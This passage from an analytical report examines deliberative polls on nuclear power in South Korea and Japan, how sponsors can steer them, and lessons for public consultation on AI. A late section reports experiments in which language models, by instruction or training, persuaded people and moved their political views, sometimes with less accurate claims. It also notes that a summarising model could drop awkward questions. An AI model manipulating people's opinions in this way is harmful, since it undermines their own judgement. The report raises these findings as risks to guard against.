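| Total | 265 | 191 | 15 | 471 |

Only 33 people switched sides, while 269, more than half the group, ended on the side where they had started.

Isozaki writes that most of the undecided ended up in favour of finishing the reactors. This is barely true, since 81 of the 161 favoured it and 73 opposed it. Chance could easily produce a gap of eight.

The lead for resuming grew from 36 people to 74, mostly because of the 33 people who switched sides. Of these, 23 moved towards resuming and 10 moved away, a net gain of 13. Each switch changes the lead by two, because one camp loses a vote and the other gains it, so the switchers account for 26 of the 38 extra votes in the lead. People who started undecided account for eight, and people who left a camp to become undecided account for the other four. If switches in either direction had been equally likely, a split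 as uneven as 23 to 10 would have occurred about four times in a hundred. So there was probably a real shift towards the reactors, but it involved few people.

Nearly nine in ten of the participants who arrived at the three-day forum undecided had chosen a side by the last day. Kim, Lee and Ngumo (2019), in *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation*, count about 130 undecided participants before the forum and about 13 after it, while the Committee's percentages imply about 116 and 15. The forum may have persuaded these participants, or they may have felt that it was time to decide.

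### Age and reasons

According to the Committee's figures, support for resuming construction rose most among young people, from 17.9 to 56.8 per cent for those in their twenties and from 19.5 to 52.3 per cent for those in their thirties. Final support was 77.5 per cent among people aged 60 or over, 60.5 per cent among those in their fifties and 45.3 per cent among those in their forties, the only age group in which a majority favoured stopping.

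The official verification committee nevertheless found hardly any demographic differences in how opinions changed. This is hard to reconcile with the age figures, unless the committee counted movement in both directions together. The one exception was political outlook, as progressives became more progressive in their answers and conservatives more conservative.

Kim, Lee and Ngumo also found that participants concerned about safety or the environment were more likely to vote to stop, which matches the two camps' ratings. Concern about electricity bills or the effect on industry was not linked to the vote, and neither was income or living near a nuclear plant. The authors work at a graduate school founded by the power company that owns the reactors' operator, but they used the Committee's survey data.

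The participants' ratings of what was important barely changed during the forum, except those for the effect on industry, yet more than a hundred people reached a decision. The forum seems to have helped them apply their existing priorities to the question of two half-built reactors. This is a more modest result than changing people's values, but it is useful because many people care about both safety and a reliable supply and don't know what that implies for a particular plant.

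### Japan in 2012

Participants in Japan's poll scored three scenarios for 2030, in which nuclear power supplied none, about 15 per cent, or 20 to 25 per cent of the country's electricity. Scores ran from 0 (strongly opposed) to 10 (strongly in favour). Sone's committee counted each person as a supporter of the scenario they had scored highest, provided the score was at least 6.

| Scenario supported (per cent) | All 6,849 by telephone | The 285 participants, by telephone | The 285, on arrival | The 285, at the end |
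|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 26.8 | 32.6 | 41.1 | 46.7 |
| 15 per cent | 14.3 | 16.8 | 18.2 | 15.4 |
| 20 to 25 per cent | 9.9 | 13.0 | 13.3 | 13.0 |
| Several equally | 25.8 | 23.9 | 13.7 | 15.4 |
| None | 23.3 | 13.7 | 13.7 | 9.5 |

Support for zero nuclear power rose by 14 points among the participants, and more than half of the rise came before they met. The average score for the zero scenario hardly changed in that first period (6.92 by telephone and 6.90 on arrival) and ended at 7.31. The scores for the other two scenarios fell, from 6.07 to 5.16 for the 15 per cent scenario and from 4.28 to 3.37 for the highest one. Participants came to favour abolishing nuclear power only slightly more, but they became much less willing to accept the alternatives.

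Many people also changed their answers in ways the totals don't show. Support for the highest scenario stayed at about 13 per cent throughout, though around six in ten of its supporters left it between one survey and the next and others replaced them. On the zero scenario, 149 of the 285 people gave the same kind of answer (for, against or neutral) all three times. Eighteen went from opposing it to supporting it, and 18 went the other way. The net gain came from 60 people who started out neutral, of whom 33 ended in favour and 12 against. In Korea, by contrast, the undecided split almost evenly, and more of the switchers went one way than the other.

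Sone's committee attributed the result to the participants' concern for safety and their distrust of official information. On a ten-point scale of trust, power companies averaged 1.8, the government 2.6 and nuclear specialists 4.0. The committee also thought the zero scenario had gained from being easy to understand, whereas nobody could tell whether 15 per cent was a final target or a stage on the way to zero. If organisers word a compromise option vaguely, it may lose votes for its wording alone.

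### Why the two polls seemed to move apart

In *Nuclear Policy Decision Making and Deliberative Democracy*, Matsui (2020) identifies three differences between the polls. In Japan's poll, participants were far less representative of the population, interest groups played no part, and the government was much less committed to the result.

The second difference probably mattered most for the direction of change. The Korean participants spent a month hearing the nuclear industry make its case, while the Japanese participants read a briefing and questioned a panel. The sample explains why support for zero nuclear power started 6 points higher in the Japanese poll than in the telephone sample, but it does not easily explain why that support kept rising. A weak government commitment might make people study less hard, but it is difficult to see why it would turn them against nuclear power.

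Trust in nuclear specialists probably contributed as well. In Japan, a year after Fukushima, participants rated their trust in these specialists below the midpoint of the scale. In Korea, specialists were the only source of information that participants rated above 5 out of 7, and Joo and colleagues consider this an important reason for the verdict.

The contrast is also smaller than it looks, because the two polls' main questions differed. Most Korean participants also wanted less nuclear power in the long term, and Matsui notes that support for a phase-out grew during the deliberation. On the question both polls asked, the two groups moved in the same direction.

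### Do good arguments change minds?

If deliberation works as its supporters hope, people should change their minds more in groups that argue well. The researchers who ran the Hamaoka event in 2019 tested this on the 65 people who met in person. The participants filled in a survey, talked in eight small groups for 90 minutes, questioned four experts, talked for another 90 minutes and filled in the survey again. A facilitator led each group.

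The researchers transcribed 4,178 recorded statements and scored them with a version of the Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists devised for parliamentary debates. The index rates qualities such as how well speakers justify their positions and how much respect they show. It fits ordinary conversation poorly, and Japanese listeners often interject brief acknowledgements that break one remark into several. The researchers therefore simplified the scores to yes or no. Two coders who did not know the purpose of the study marked whether each statement contained an opinion, a reason or a personal experience. About 82 per cent contained an opinion and 25 per cent a reason. Only 99 statements, or 2 per cent, mentioned a personal experience, such as a visit to the plant or a power cut.

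Participants responded to 11 survey statements about who should decide whether to restart the plant. The researchers combined the responses into three scales: trust in the usual decision-makers, priority for the places nearest the plant, and the national interest. They measured how far each person moved on each scale, in either direction, and looked for features of the group associated with more movement.

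Groups that gave more reasons did not change their minds more. Groups with a higher share of personal stories changed their opinions more about the usual decision-makers, less about the national interest, and no more or less about local priority. The researchers could not explain the opposite effects. Telling a story did not predict a change in the teller's own opinion, so the researchers suspect that stories affect opinions through the group.

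These results are fragile. There were only eight groups, and each told between 9 and 16 stories but made between 271 and 854 statements. A group's "share of stories" therefore mostly measured how many short remarks its members made. The effect also seems too large to come from stories alone. About one extra story per hundred statements went with an increase of about 0.24 in how far people's opinions moved on the usual decision-makers, when the average movement was only 0.41.

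The Finnish research on which the study builds had found more support for the idea that argument changes opinions. Himmelroos and Christensen used the same index in their 2014 analysis of a Finnish mini-public on nuclear power. Well-reasoned discussion and awareness of the issue both predicted changes of opinion, but the model accounted for less than a fifth of the variation between people. David Sanders tested five explanations for opinion change on a deliberative poll with participants from across the European Union, and reported in 2012 that none was satisfactory.

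### Learning and group pressure

The Korean participants did learn, but this does not seem to explain why their opinions changed. In the fourth wave, 68.5 per cent of them correctly answered at least six of the Committee's eight factual questions about energy. The verification committee found that opinions on both the reactors and long-term policy changed regardless of how much participants learned. It concluded that there was no evidence that deliberation caused the changes. In Japan, Sone's committee also found no link between how much of the briefing people read and which scenario they chose.

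Participants may still have learned something. Eight questions cover very little of what a person might learn in a month, and none could test whether someone had begun to understand a neighbour's worries. But a rising quiz score is poor evidence that a result is well considered, and organisers still cite such scores. After Korea's 2020 deliberation on spent fuel, the review committee pointed to a question on energy imports that 48.2 per cent had answered correctly in the first survey and 68.5 per cent in the fourth, according to Asia Business Daily. Some participants may have looked up the answer after the first survey.

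Group pressure could also explain the changes in opinion. The verification committee analysed who spoke after whom in the Korean small groups and found that a few people did much of the talking. The moderators also spoke too much, so participants tended to present their views to the moderator instead of debating with one another. The committee thought that if the dominant speakers favoured one side, people in the minority might well have kept quiet. But one participant told Joo and colleagues that everyone had a fair chance to speak, and participants rated the fairness of their discussions 6.3 out of 7 on average.

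The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has warned of group polarisation, in which people who lean one way before a discussion lean further that way after it. If opinions moved at random, about half of all groups would move further in the direction they already leaned. About half the Korean groups did so on the reactors, so there is no sign of polarisation on that question. On long-term nuclear policy, two-thirds did. With 48 groups, an imbalance this large would occur by chance only about three times in a hundred, and the verification committee concluded that the deliberation had encouraged polarisation to some extent.

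It also checked whether members' views had become more alike. Views on the reactors became more varied in 87.5 per cent of the groups, probably because undecided members had taken a side. Views on long-term policy became more alike in two-thirds of the groups. Group pressure may therefore have helped to produce the majority for less nuclear power, but it is a weak explanation of the vote to finish the reactors.

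The better-off members did not dominate either. In most groups, opinion moved towards the views of women, people without degrees and people on low incomes. The verification committee was unsure whether to welcome this, because opinion had also moved away from the views of members who knew more about the subject at the start.

### What a control group would add

Some participants would have changed their minds without attending anything. Newspapers covered the reactors throughout the autumn of 2017, and people who had told a pollster that they were undecided may have started to pay attention. A control group measures this. Organisers put the same questions at the same times to similar people who do not take part, and then subtract:

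effect = (participants after − participants before) − (control after − control before)

Suppose support for a proposal rises from 40 to 55 per cent among participants and from 40 to 47 per cent in the control group. The programme then accounts for 8 of the 15 points.

The Korean deliberation had no control group, although one would have been cheap. The Committee had more than 4,500 volunteers left over and could have telephoned a thousand of them again in October. Those people had been just as willing to take part and had seen the same news.

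Ordinary opinion polls are the nearest substitute. *Public opinion split over proposed shutdown of two nuclear reactors* (Lim, 2017) reported in September that Gallup Korea's repeated surveys showed a divided public. If the country stayed divided while the participants moved towards finishing the reactors, the news alone probably did not change the participants' minds. But the comparison is rough, because the pollsters worded their questions differently and interviewed people who had not volunteered to take part in a deliberation.

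A control group also helps to show whether the effects last. In 2019, more than 500 American voters deliberated for a weekend in America in One Room. Fishkin and colleagues reported in 2024 that the participants' voting still differed from that of a control group about a year later. The researchers in Korea, Japan and Hamaoka took their last measurement at the end of the final discussion, when the arguments were fresh and the other participants were still in the room. Nobody knows, for example, how many of the 471 Koreans would have voted the same way later.

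### How much a change of opinion proves

A large shift shows that the first survey would have been a poor guide to what people think after studying a subject, but not that their second opinion is better. The Korean campaigners for nuclear power believed that information had persuaded people to support it. Sone's committee suggested that the more the Japanese public deliberated, the readier it would be to move from nuclear to green energy. Both were reading their own hopes into a trend. A slanted briefing, a persuasive last speaker or a forceful member of the group could produce the same data.

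A lack of change does not show that deliberation failed either. Someone who still favours a reactor after hearing the strongest case against it has a better-tested opinion than before, but the survey records no change. In the final Korean survey, 96.5 per cent of participants sympathised with the arguments for their own side and only 28.8 per cent with those for the other. A sponsor that judges its organisers by how much opinion changes also gives them a reason to provide a one-sided briefing.

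Better tests of a verdict are whether participants' votes fit the priorities they gave, as they largely did in Korea, and whether participants can describe the other side's best argument. Organisers can also run the whole programme twice, with different participants and moderators. If both panels reach the same result, a single speaker or dominant participant is unlikely to have caused it.

### Fixing the decision rule in advance

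After a workshop on 8 and 9 September, a few days before the participants' programme began, the Committee decided how it would interpret the vote. It considered following whichever option led by even one vote, but decided that the gap had to exceed the sampling error. Otherwise, it would weigh the trend across the waves, the participants' backgrounds, their views on nuclear policy and the size of the gap. The opponents of the reactors had proposed voting again until one option had at least half the votes.

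Joo and colleagues criticise the Committee for settling this midway without consulting the two camps, and think a gap of one or two points would have caused chaos. They are probably right. If the final vote had been 51 to 49 for resuming, the count would have favoured the reactors, but the shrinking lead and the wish for less nuclear power would have pointed the other way, so the Committee's nine unelected members would have had to decide. The rule would also have accepted a 5-point lead, which chance could easily explain.

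Statistical significance indicates how confident sponsors can be that most of the public agrees with the panel. Sponsors often use it as a decision rule, but if they have to choose anyway, and a mistake in either direction would be equally bad, the option with more votes is the better choice even when its lead is tiny. Requiring a larger lead makes sense when one mistake would do more harm than the other.

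The benefits office faces both situations. Its 200 participants compare the options in pairs: A (an officer signs every decision), B (the agent may approve claims by itself) and C (the agent may also refuse them). A wrong choice of B would mostly cost public money, whereas a wrong choice of C would leave some disabled people without income they are owed. Before the first session, the director could therefore publish this rule:

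1. The office moves from A to B if more than half the participants prefer B to A. At 100 votes each, it stays with A.
2. If B has beaten A, the office goes on to C only if at least 114 of the 200 prefer C to B. With fewer, it adopts B.
3. The claimants' veto on C still applies.

If the region were evenly split between B and C, the draw would produce 114 or more votes for C only about three times in a hundred. A result of 108 to 92 for C would fall short of 114 and lead to B, and the director would have to explain why the option with more votes had lost. That explanation is much easier if the rule was public before anyone voted.

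The director can apply the rule without the third comparison, between A and C, but it helps check whether people understood the options. Someone who prefers C to A would normally prefer B to A, because B lies between them. If many people answer otherwise, they have probably misunderstood an option, and the organisers should clear this up before the final vote.

The rule does not use changes in opinion during the deliberation. The office should still measure them and include a control group, even though that means inviting several thousand more residents. If support for C jumped in only one discussion group, the organisers would want to know what happened there. They could also ask everyone again when the director reviews the arrangement after a year.

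## Preventing sponsors and interest groups from steering the outcome

A sponsor that publishes its decision rule in advance cannot choose after the vote which numbers to follow, but it makes many other choices before the vote that could tilt the result. Steering means deliberate action by a sponsor or interest group to push a mini-public towards a result. It can happen at six main points, and people complained about all six in South Korea.

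| Point | What someone can do | Korean case |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to hold a deliberation | Consult the public only when it is convenient | In November 2018, 210 professors and opposition legislators proposed a referendum on the nuclear phase-out, and the government refused |
| Who sits on the organising body | Appoint allies, or exclude people who know the subject | The prime minister appointed the Committee and its chair |
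| The starting position | Begin or stop a project before asking about it | The operator suspended construction before the Committee existed |
| Who may speak | Exclude the other side's experts, or send someone powerful | The operator's president tried to give the last speech |
| Campaigning outside the room | Advertise, lobby or hand out gifts | Opponents accused the operator of giving away goods, and supporters accused the government of promoting the phase-out |
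| The reading of the result | Give a vague answer a convenient meaning | The cabinet turned a vote to "reduce" nuclear power into the phase-out it had already planned |

The dispute over the last speech shows how a camp can exploit a gap in the rules. The pro-reactor camp missed the deadline for naming its speaker for the fourth session. Around midday on 13 October, the first day of the forum, it announced that the president of Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power would speak. The Committee had already ruled that the operator could take part, so it had no clear ground for refusing. But it feared that an appearance by the head of a state company just before the vote would discredit the exercise, and the two sides reached agreement only hours before the session. This account comes from the anti-nuclear campaigner Lee Heon-seok, whom Joo and colleagues cite. A rule that a moderator reads out a written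 statement for any camp that misses the deadline would have prevented the dispute.

Pressure on participants can be hard to see. A moderator told Joo and colleagues that officials had sometimes made unnecessary "deals" with participants to stop them from leaving early, but did not say what the deals were. The officials may only have wanted good attendance figures. Even so, a sponsor's staff should not negotiate privately with people who are about to vote.

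### The charge that the ruling party used the poll

The most serious criticism of the Korean deliberation concerns the decision to hold it. Huang, Chen and Park (2021), in *Democratic innovations as a party tool*, argue that the governments of South Korea and Taiwan used public participation on nuclear power to serve their own ends. Such a government, they say, chooses the question, controls the process and decides what the answer means. On their account, either result would have served Moon in 2017. A vote to cancel the reactors would let him keep his pledge, and a vote to finish them would let him say he was following the public while still continuing the phase-out.

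Campaigners interviewed by Huang and colleagues said that the president's office planned the Korean deliberation and the prime minister's office carried it out. The government asked about two reactors, not about whether the country should use nuclear power. The campaigners also said that it allowed only three months so that the industry ministry could finish its long-term electricity plan by the autumn. Joo and colleagues found that the cabinet discussed the deliberation on 27 June without having put it on the agenda, and that the government never explained who had proposed it. They also cite a 2019 survey of 105 experts who had worked on Korean deliberations. More than 85 per cent welcomed the method's spread, but more than 90 per cent thought it inappropriate to launch a deliberation suddenly on a particular issue.

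The evidence about the government's motives is much weaker. Huang and colleagues conducted 13 interviews, eight in Taiwan and five in South Korea. The five Korean interviews, one of them with a group of three, were all with members of environmental organisations and took place in July 2018, nine months after the participants in the deliberation had voted to finish the reactors. These campaigners knew first-hand that the government had not consulted them, but they were not present when the president's office weighed its options. The researchers interviewed nobody in South Korea from the government, the Committee or the nuclear industry.

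If the ruling party had controlled the result, the poll would hardly have produced a majority for two reactors that the party and the president had promised to cancel. Huang and colleagues themselves report other facts that do not fit a captured process. Both camps could reject candidates for the Committee, the ruling party played no significant role in the poll, and the nuclear side had more money, experts and media support. After the vote, the coalition against the reactors complained that the ruling party had hidden behind the government's neutrality and stopped speaking up for its own pledge.

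The second verdict, for less nuclear power, gave the cabinet public backing for its existing phase-out policy. Huang and colleagues could point to this benefit, but it doesn't show that the government planned the verdict. The government had not even intended to ask about long-term policy.

Critics make two accusations. The first is that the government steered participants towards an answer, and there is little evidence for this. The second is that it used them to escape responsibility for a costly promise. That is plausible, but the result cannot prove or disprove it, because Moon could have gained from either verdict.

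A sponsor also needs to be able to accept either answer, or it cannot honestly promise to follow the result. From the outside, a sponsor that can accept either answer looks much like one that will get its way whatever the result. One way to tell them apart is to ask the sponsor to publish, before the first session, what it will do under each possible result. If the plans are the same, the vote decides nothing. The question about the reactors passes this test because one answer meant finishing them and the other cancelling them. The question about long-term policy does not, because the government never said what it would do if participants voted to keep or expand nuclear power.

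Huang and colleagues suggest that the legislature define which issues a government may put to public deliberation. This would make it harder for a president to call a deliberation at a convenient moment. Ireland's parliament already has this kind of control over citizens' assemblies, although a government with a majority in both houses can still get its way.

### Did the halt in construction put pressure on participants?

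Opposition politicians called the suspension illegal, and some nuclear academics said that only the country's nuclear safety regulator could stop a project it had licensed. A critic could also claim that the halt influenced the participants. The stopped work might have made cancellation seem normal, while the cost of each idle week might have made people want construction to resume.

The cost was probably too small to matter much. By the operator's estimate, it was about 4 per cent of what Jang thought the country would lose by cancelling. Participants did feel under pressure, but the moderator whom Joo and colleagues interviewed attributed this to their not being experts. They became more confident when they saw how much the experts did not know.

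A professional mediator in the same group interview instead blamed the money already spent on the half-built plant, saying that it made the economic case for finishing so persuasive that the debate was like playing on a tilted field. Continuing to build during the deliberation would have increased the advantage of those who wanted to finish the plant. Some anti-nuclear campaigners had joined the process partly because they thought time was against them while work went on. Suspending construction was therefore probably fairer than continuing it, even though it looked like prejudgement.

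The same choice arises when an authority wants to consult people about an AI system already in use. If a city keeps its face-recognition cameras running during an assembly, the cameras may come to seem permanent, but if it switches them off, supporters can cite any crime in those weeks as a reason to bring them back. A reasonable rule is to pause expansion but let existing use continue, unless the system is causing serious harm. The city should explain its choice to the participants and tell them the disadvantages of each option.

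### The spent-fuel review that lost its chair

In May 2019, the government scrapped the previous government's plan for spent nuclear fuel and appointed a new 15-member committee to review the policy with the public. The review ran until 2021.

A preparatory group had tried to settle the ground rules first. It agreed on the aim of the review and on 27 topics under ten headings, according to material for a National Assembly forum in July 2019. But it could not agree on who should sit on the committee or which residents to consult, so it forwarded the majority's view. It did not discuss how to consult them. The review later ran into trouble on these points.

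Anti-nuclear groups refused to take part. By June 2020, two committee members had resigned and two more had long been absent. The organisers postponed the first national forum, planned for 19 to 21 June, because they could not assemble a panel of experts. Moon Chaeseok reported in *Expansion Deliberation Process, 150 Citizen Participants OT on 27th* that six of the nine members at a meeting on 24 June wanted to carry on. The chair, Jeong Jeong-hwa, was one of the three who disagreed, and he resigned two days later.

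When Jeong Jeonghwa resigned as chair of the Used Nuclear Fuel Review Committee, he said he had failed to overcome "the wall of distrust" between anti-nuclear groups and the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Energy, which oversees the nuclear industry and was running the review. Moon Chaeseok's *Jeong Jeonghwa, Chair of the Used Nuclear Fuel Review Committee, Resigns* reports that Jeong apologised for spending a year and a large budget without reaching a conclusion. He blamed the ministry most, because it had not dispelled the suspicion that it only wanted to expand storage at the Wolsong plant quickly. He proposed a new committee that would include the anti-nuclear groups and answer to the president or prime minister, and he urged those groups to take a serious part in it.

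The ministry rejected the criticism the same day, as Kim Bo-kyung reported in *Ministry of Industry*. It said it had chosen neutral experts, following the example of the 2017 Committee, and that the law made the review the industry minister's responsibility. It also said the critics were contradicting themselves by stressing the importance of public deliberation, refusing to take part and then complaining of unfairness from outside.

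The ministry had a point about the boycott. If a group can discredit a process by staying away, it has an unauthorized veto. The legal argument was weaker, because Jeong was asking for much the same arrangement the government itself had chosen in June 2017, when it decided that the prime minister's policy office would run the reactor deliberation more objectively than the industry ministry.

The committee appointed a new chair on 1 July, Kim So-young, a professor of science and technology policy, and the review continued. Two more members resigned after Jeong, according to Asia Economy. In July, 510 citizens from 13 regions met by video for three days (Lim, 2020, *Public debate on spent fuel from nuclear power plants begins*).

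### The panel near the Wolsong plant

The dispute about local opinion was sharper because it led to an immediate decision. The Wolsong plant had almost run out of room for spent fuel, and the operator wanted to build seven more storage units. The committee expected the existing units to be full by March 2022. Construction would take 19 months, so the government said work had to start by August 2020, or three reactors might have to shut down.

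This deadline became the main argument against any pause, yet the date had moved twice. It was 2019 in the figures for the previous public consultation, in 2014, and the end of 2021 in an estimate from 2019. The changes do not prove dishonesty, since reactors that run less produce less waste. But a sponsor that supplies the deadline also decides how much time there is for objections. An independent engineer should check such a date before the process begins.

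The organisers surveyed 3,000 residents of Gyeongju, found 722 willing to take part, and drew 150 participants and 15 reserves by lottery. Residents' meetings in one of the towns near the plant had already collapsed three times. In *The Quiet Wolsong... Division After Public Debate on Maekseuteo Expansion*, one resident told Moon Chaeseok of losing touch with a neighbour for over a month because of the dispute.

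After 118 of the 145 participants backed expansion, the government approved the project on 20 August. Five days later, Ryu Ho-jeong, a legislator from the small left-wing Justice Party, published a list of 21 participants who she said worked for the operator's partner companies or suppliers. The committee's spokesperson replied that the organisers had excluded the operator's employees, their families and other connected people from the original 3,000 (Asia Economy). He added that other participants would have noticed any insiders during the discussions.

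That reply was not conclusive, because many people in a town that depends on a nuclear plant may work for a supplier without telling the rest of their group. But even if all 21 had voted in favour and the organisers had removed them, 97 of the remaining 124 participants, or 78 per cent, would still have supported expansion. This calculation does not show whether insiders influenced other people in the discussions. The refusal of opponents to speak and the absence of neighbouring Ulsan are stronger reasons to doubt the result.

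Organisers can ask every volunteer to declare any financial links, and can publish the totals. They can also decide in advance what to do if one camp walks out. In that case, independent specialists could present the camp's published arguments, and the final report should state prominently that the camp did not take part.

### How the safeguards of 2017 performed

In 2017, the Committee guarded against steering mainly by publishing its minutes, seeking the consent of both camps and letting an outside body check its work.

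The committee published transcripts of its full meetings and briefed journalists after each one. It released only summaries for the four subcommittees that prepared the work on law, surveys, deliberation and communication. Nobody was responsible for keeping a complete record. The website where participants had put questions to the experts closed on 18 November, before the official verification committee could examine it. Published minutes are useful only if they cover the meetings where people draft the proposals, and if someone preserves the rest of the evidence.

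Letting both camps reject candidates did more to protect the process. Academic bodies nominated 29 people for the Committee, the camps removed names, and the government chose from the remaining 17. The verification committee thought this was one reason the exercise met no major resistance. However, the camps objected to some people because they had done research on the subject. The Committee ended up with no energy specialist, and outside experts from the contractor seem to have designed much of the deliberation.

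The camps had to push for a regular say. On 7 August the Citizen Movement complained that the Committee had met three times without formally meeting either side. The Committee then set up a council with both camps, which met seven times but did not commit them to accepting the outcome. On 15 September the pro-reactor delegation publicly asked its opponents whether they would accept the result or go on threatening to leave. Both camps eventually accepted it. The contrast with the spent-fuel review suggests that it is worth agreeing on the organisers and rules first, even if this takes months.

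The verification committee examined the sourcebook, the survey and the small-group discussions, and its members attended the forum. Much of what outsiders know about the weaknesses of the process comes from the committee's report. For example, the committee found that people willing to take part differed from others in income, party support and political outlook, so it advised the government to treat the result as a reference and not as a direct means of making the decision.

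That advice came too late. The report describes the closure of the website on 18 November, so it must date from at least three weeks after the cabinet adopted the result. The Committee did not provide survey data for the report as the data came in. The report also does not examine why the government chose a public deliberation, which is the point that Huang and colleagues criticise most.

A verifier would be more useful with access to the data from the first day and the power to postpone the vote. It should publish a short report before the sponsor decides, even if the full report takes months.

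### When a company pays for a forum on its own product

A company's forum on AI is more likely to be steered than the Korean deliberation was, because the company may control all six points in the table. It can choose the question, hire the organisers, supply the evidence and decide how to read the answers. It also faces no election or parliamentary opposition. Meta, for instance, has commissioned forums on how its chatbots should behave, run with Fishkin's centre at Stanford.

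A sponsor can settle the most important issue through its choice of question, even if the participants are representative and the discussion is fair. A company that asks how its companion chatbot should talk to teenagers has already decided that teenagers may use it. A fair forum would also let participants choose to limit or end teenagers' use. A company that will not say how it would respond to either choice is doing market research.

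A research centre that organises a citizens' jury and hopes for another contract has a reason to avoid embarrassing its client, even if nobody asks it to. The same problem arises when the client is a charity or trade union. The sponsor can reduce this problem by paying the whole fee in advance to an independent foundation, which then chooses the organisers. The contract should let the organisers publish the briefing, the questions and the anonymised data without the sponsor's permission. Critics of the product should sit on the group that vets the briefing.

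### Chatbots as advisers, mediators and note-takers

AI can also influence how a mini-public works, whatever its subject. McKinney's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Citizens’ Assemblies* identifies eleven uses of AI over the life of an assembly. McKinney thinks they could make assemblies more democratic and more capable, but only if organisers proceed cautiously. The people who choose and instruct an AI system gain influence that participants may not notice.

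Participants will probably use chatbots between sessions, whether or not the organisers provide one. Someone studying a sourcebook at home, as the Korean participants did, could now ask a chatbot which side was right. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which almost 77,000 people in Britain conversed with 19 language models on 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27 per cent more so. Tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less. The methods worked largely by filling the conversation with information, and where they made a model more persuasive, they also made its claims less accurate.

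Another experiment found a larger role for personal details. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 Americans debate either a person or the language model GPT-4 online. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81 per cent higher than with a human opponent. Without them, the difference between GPT-4 and a human opponent was not statistically significant. Organisers should therefore keep the information they use to select participants away from any AI system.

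A model can influence people without being asked to win an argument. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Fisher and colleagues asked about 300 American Democrats and Republicans to form opinions on unfamiliar policies and divide a city's budget with help from a chatbot. They had instructed some of the chatbots to lean left or right. Participants tended to move towards the chatbot's position, even when it conflicted with their own party's. Members of a citizens' assembly face similar tasks, usually on subjects they know little about at first.

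In these experiments, individuals talked to a chatbot for a short time. Members of a mini-public also hear opposing advocates and one another, which may weaken the effect, but they can consult the same system repeatedly over weeks.

AI mediation has produced more encouraging results. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a system that writes statements a group might endorse. Members of small British groups submitted written opinions, and the system drafted several statements and predicted which ones the members would prefer. The members criticised the leading draft, and the system revised it. In experiments with more than 5,000 people, participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. The groups' views also moved closer together, and the revised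 statements took account of minority criticisms.

However, the human mediators were other participants, not professionals, so the experiment does not show that the system would outperform a trained moderator. The researchers also measured whether people liked a statement, not whether it was wise, and a group can endorse a statement that avoids the hardest question. Whoever instructs the system could tell it to look for agreement on a sponsor's preferred terms, and each group would see only its own drafts.

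Summaries present a more ordinary risk. Speakers at the Korean forum did not have time to answer most of the groups' questions. An organiser today might have an AI model merge such questions and choose which ones to ask. If the model left out awkward questions, it would change what everyone heard, even if it summarised the rest perfectly.

Organisers can check for this by hand. Suppose that a model summarises 400 comments and leaves out the point of one comment in 20. If a person compares 60 randomly chosen comments with the summary, the chance of finding at least one omission is about 95 per cent:

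1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95

A check this small would probably miss an omission that affected only two or three people, so participants should also be able to see every original comment and report what is missing.

The organisers can apply the same caution to any AI system used in the deliberation. They should publish its instructions, keep records of its conversations with names removed, and never use a model from a company whose product is under discussion. They can also have people moderate half the groups and AI moderate the others, then compare how opinions change. Human moderators are an imperfect standard, since those at the Korean forum talked too much. But if opinion moves towards the sponsor's position only in the groups with an AI moderator, the organisers have good reason to delay the vote and find out why.

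## What governments did with the results

A well-run mini-public can still change nothing, because the sponsor decides what happens afterwards. Governments responded very differently to these five verdicts, four of them on nuclear questions:

| Verdict | Promise beforehand | Time to respond | Response | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea 2017: finish two reactors | To follow the result | 4 days | Resumed construction | Yes |
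| Korea 2017: reduce nuclear power | None on this question | 4 days | Confirmed the planned phase-out | Until 2022 |
| Japan 2012: most support for zero nuclear power | To take account of public debate | 6 weeks | Adopted a goal of zero in the 2030s, then weakened it | About three months |
| South Australia 2016: refuse foreign nuclear waste | To state a position by the end of the year | 8 days | Proposed a referendum | The premier dropped the waste plan in 2017 |
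| Jeju, Korea, 2018: refuse a for-profit hospital | No binding promise | 2 months | Licensed the hospital | The province revoked the licence in 2019 |

### What became of the Korean reactors and the phase-out

The operator has renamed the two reactors Saeul 3 and 4. Unit 3 achieved its first sustained chain reaction on 12 April 2026 (World Nuclear News, *Third unit at Korea's Saeul plant starts up*, 2026), and the operator was aiming for commercial operation in October (Patel, *Saeul 3’s Nine-Year Nuclear Odyssey to Operation*, 2026). Unit 4 was still under construction in the summer.

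The original plan was to open the reactors in March 2021 and March 2022, so unit 3 is more than five years late. The three-month suspension can explain only about a twentieth of that delay. Engineers also strengthened the plant during construction to meet newer safety requirements, which probably accounts for some of the rest.

The participants' other verdict, for less nuclear power, guided policy for a much shorter time. Jang (2017), in *South Korea’s Nuclear Energy Debate*, expected it to give Moon's phase-out some domestic legitimacy. But Yoon Suk-yeol campaigned against the phase-out, won the presidency in March 2022 and scrapped it. The phase-out would have taken some 45 years, according to World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in South Korea* (2026). Korean presidents serve a single five-year term, so nine in a row would have had to keep to it.

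Two of the six planned reactors that the cabinet cancelled in 2017, Shin Hanul 3 and 4, are now under construction. The government's 2025 electricity plan raises nuclear power's share of generation from 30.7 per cent in 2023 to 35.2 per cent in 2038. In 2017, only 9.7 per cent of participants had wanted to expand nuclear power. The early closure of Wolsong 1 in December 2019 is one of the few parts of the phase-out that remain in place.

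The government could carry out the vote on the reactors with one decision, which became harder to reverse each year as spending and construction continued. The vote for less nuclear power depended on every later government to keep limiting it. Most limits on AI also depend on later officials to uphold them. If an assembly votes that police may use face recognition only at certain places, the next police chief can add more places unless a law or contract prevents it.

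### New reactors by opinion poll, 2026

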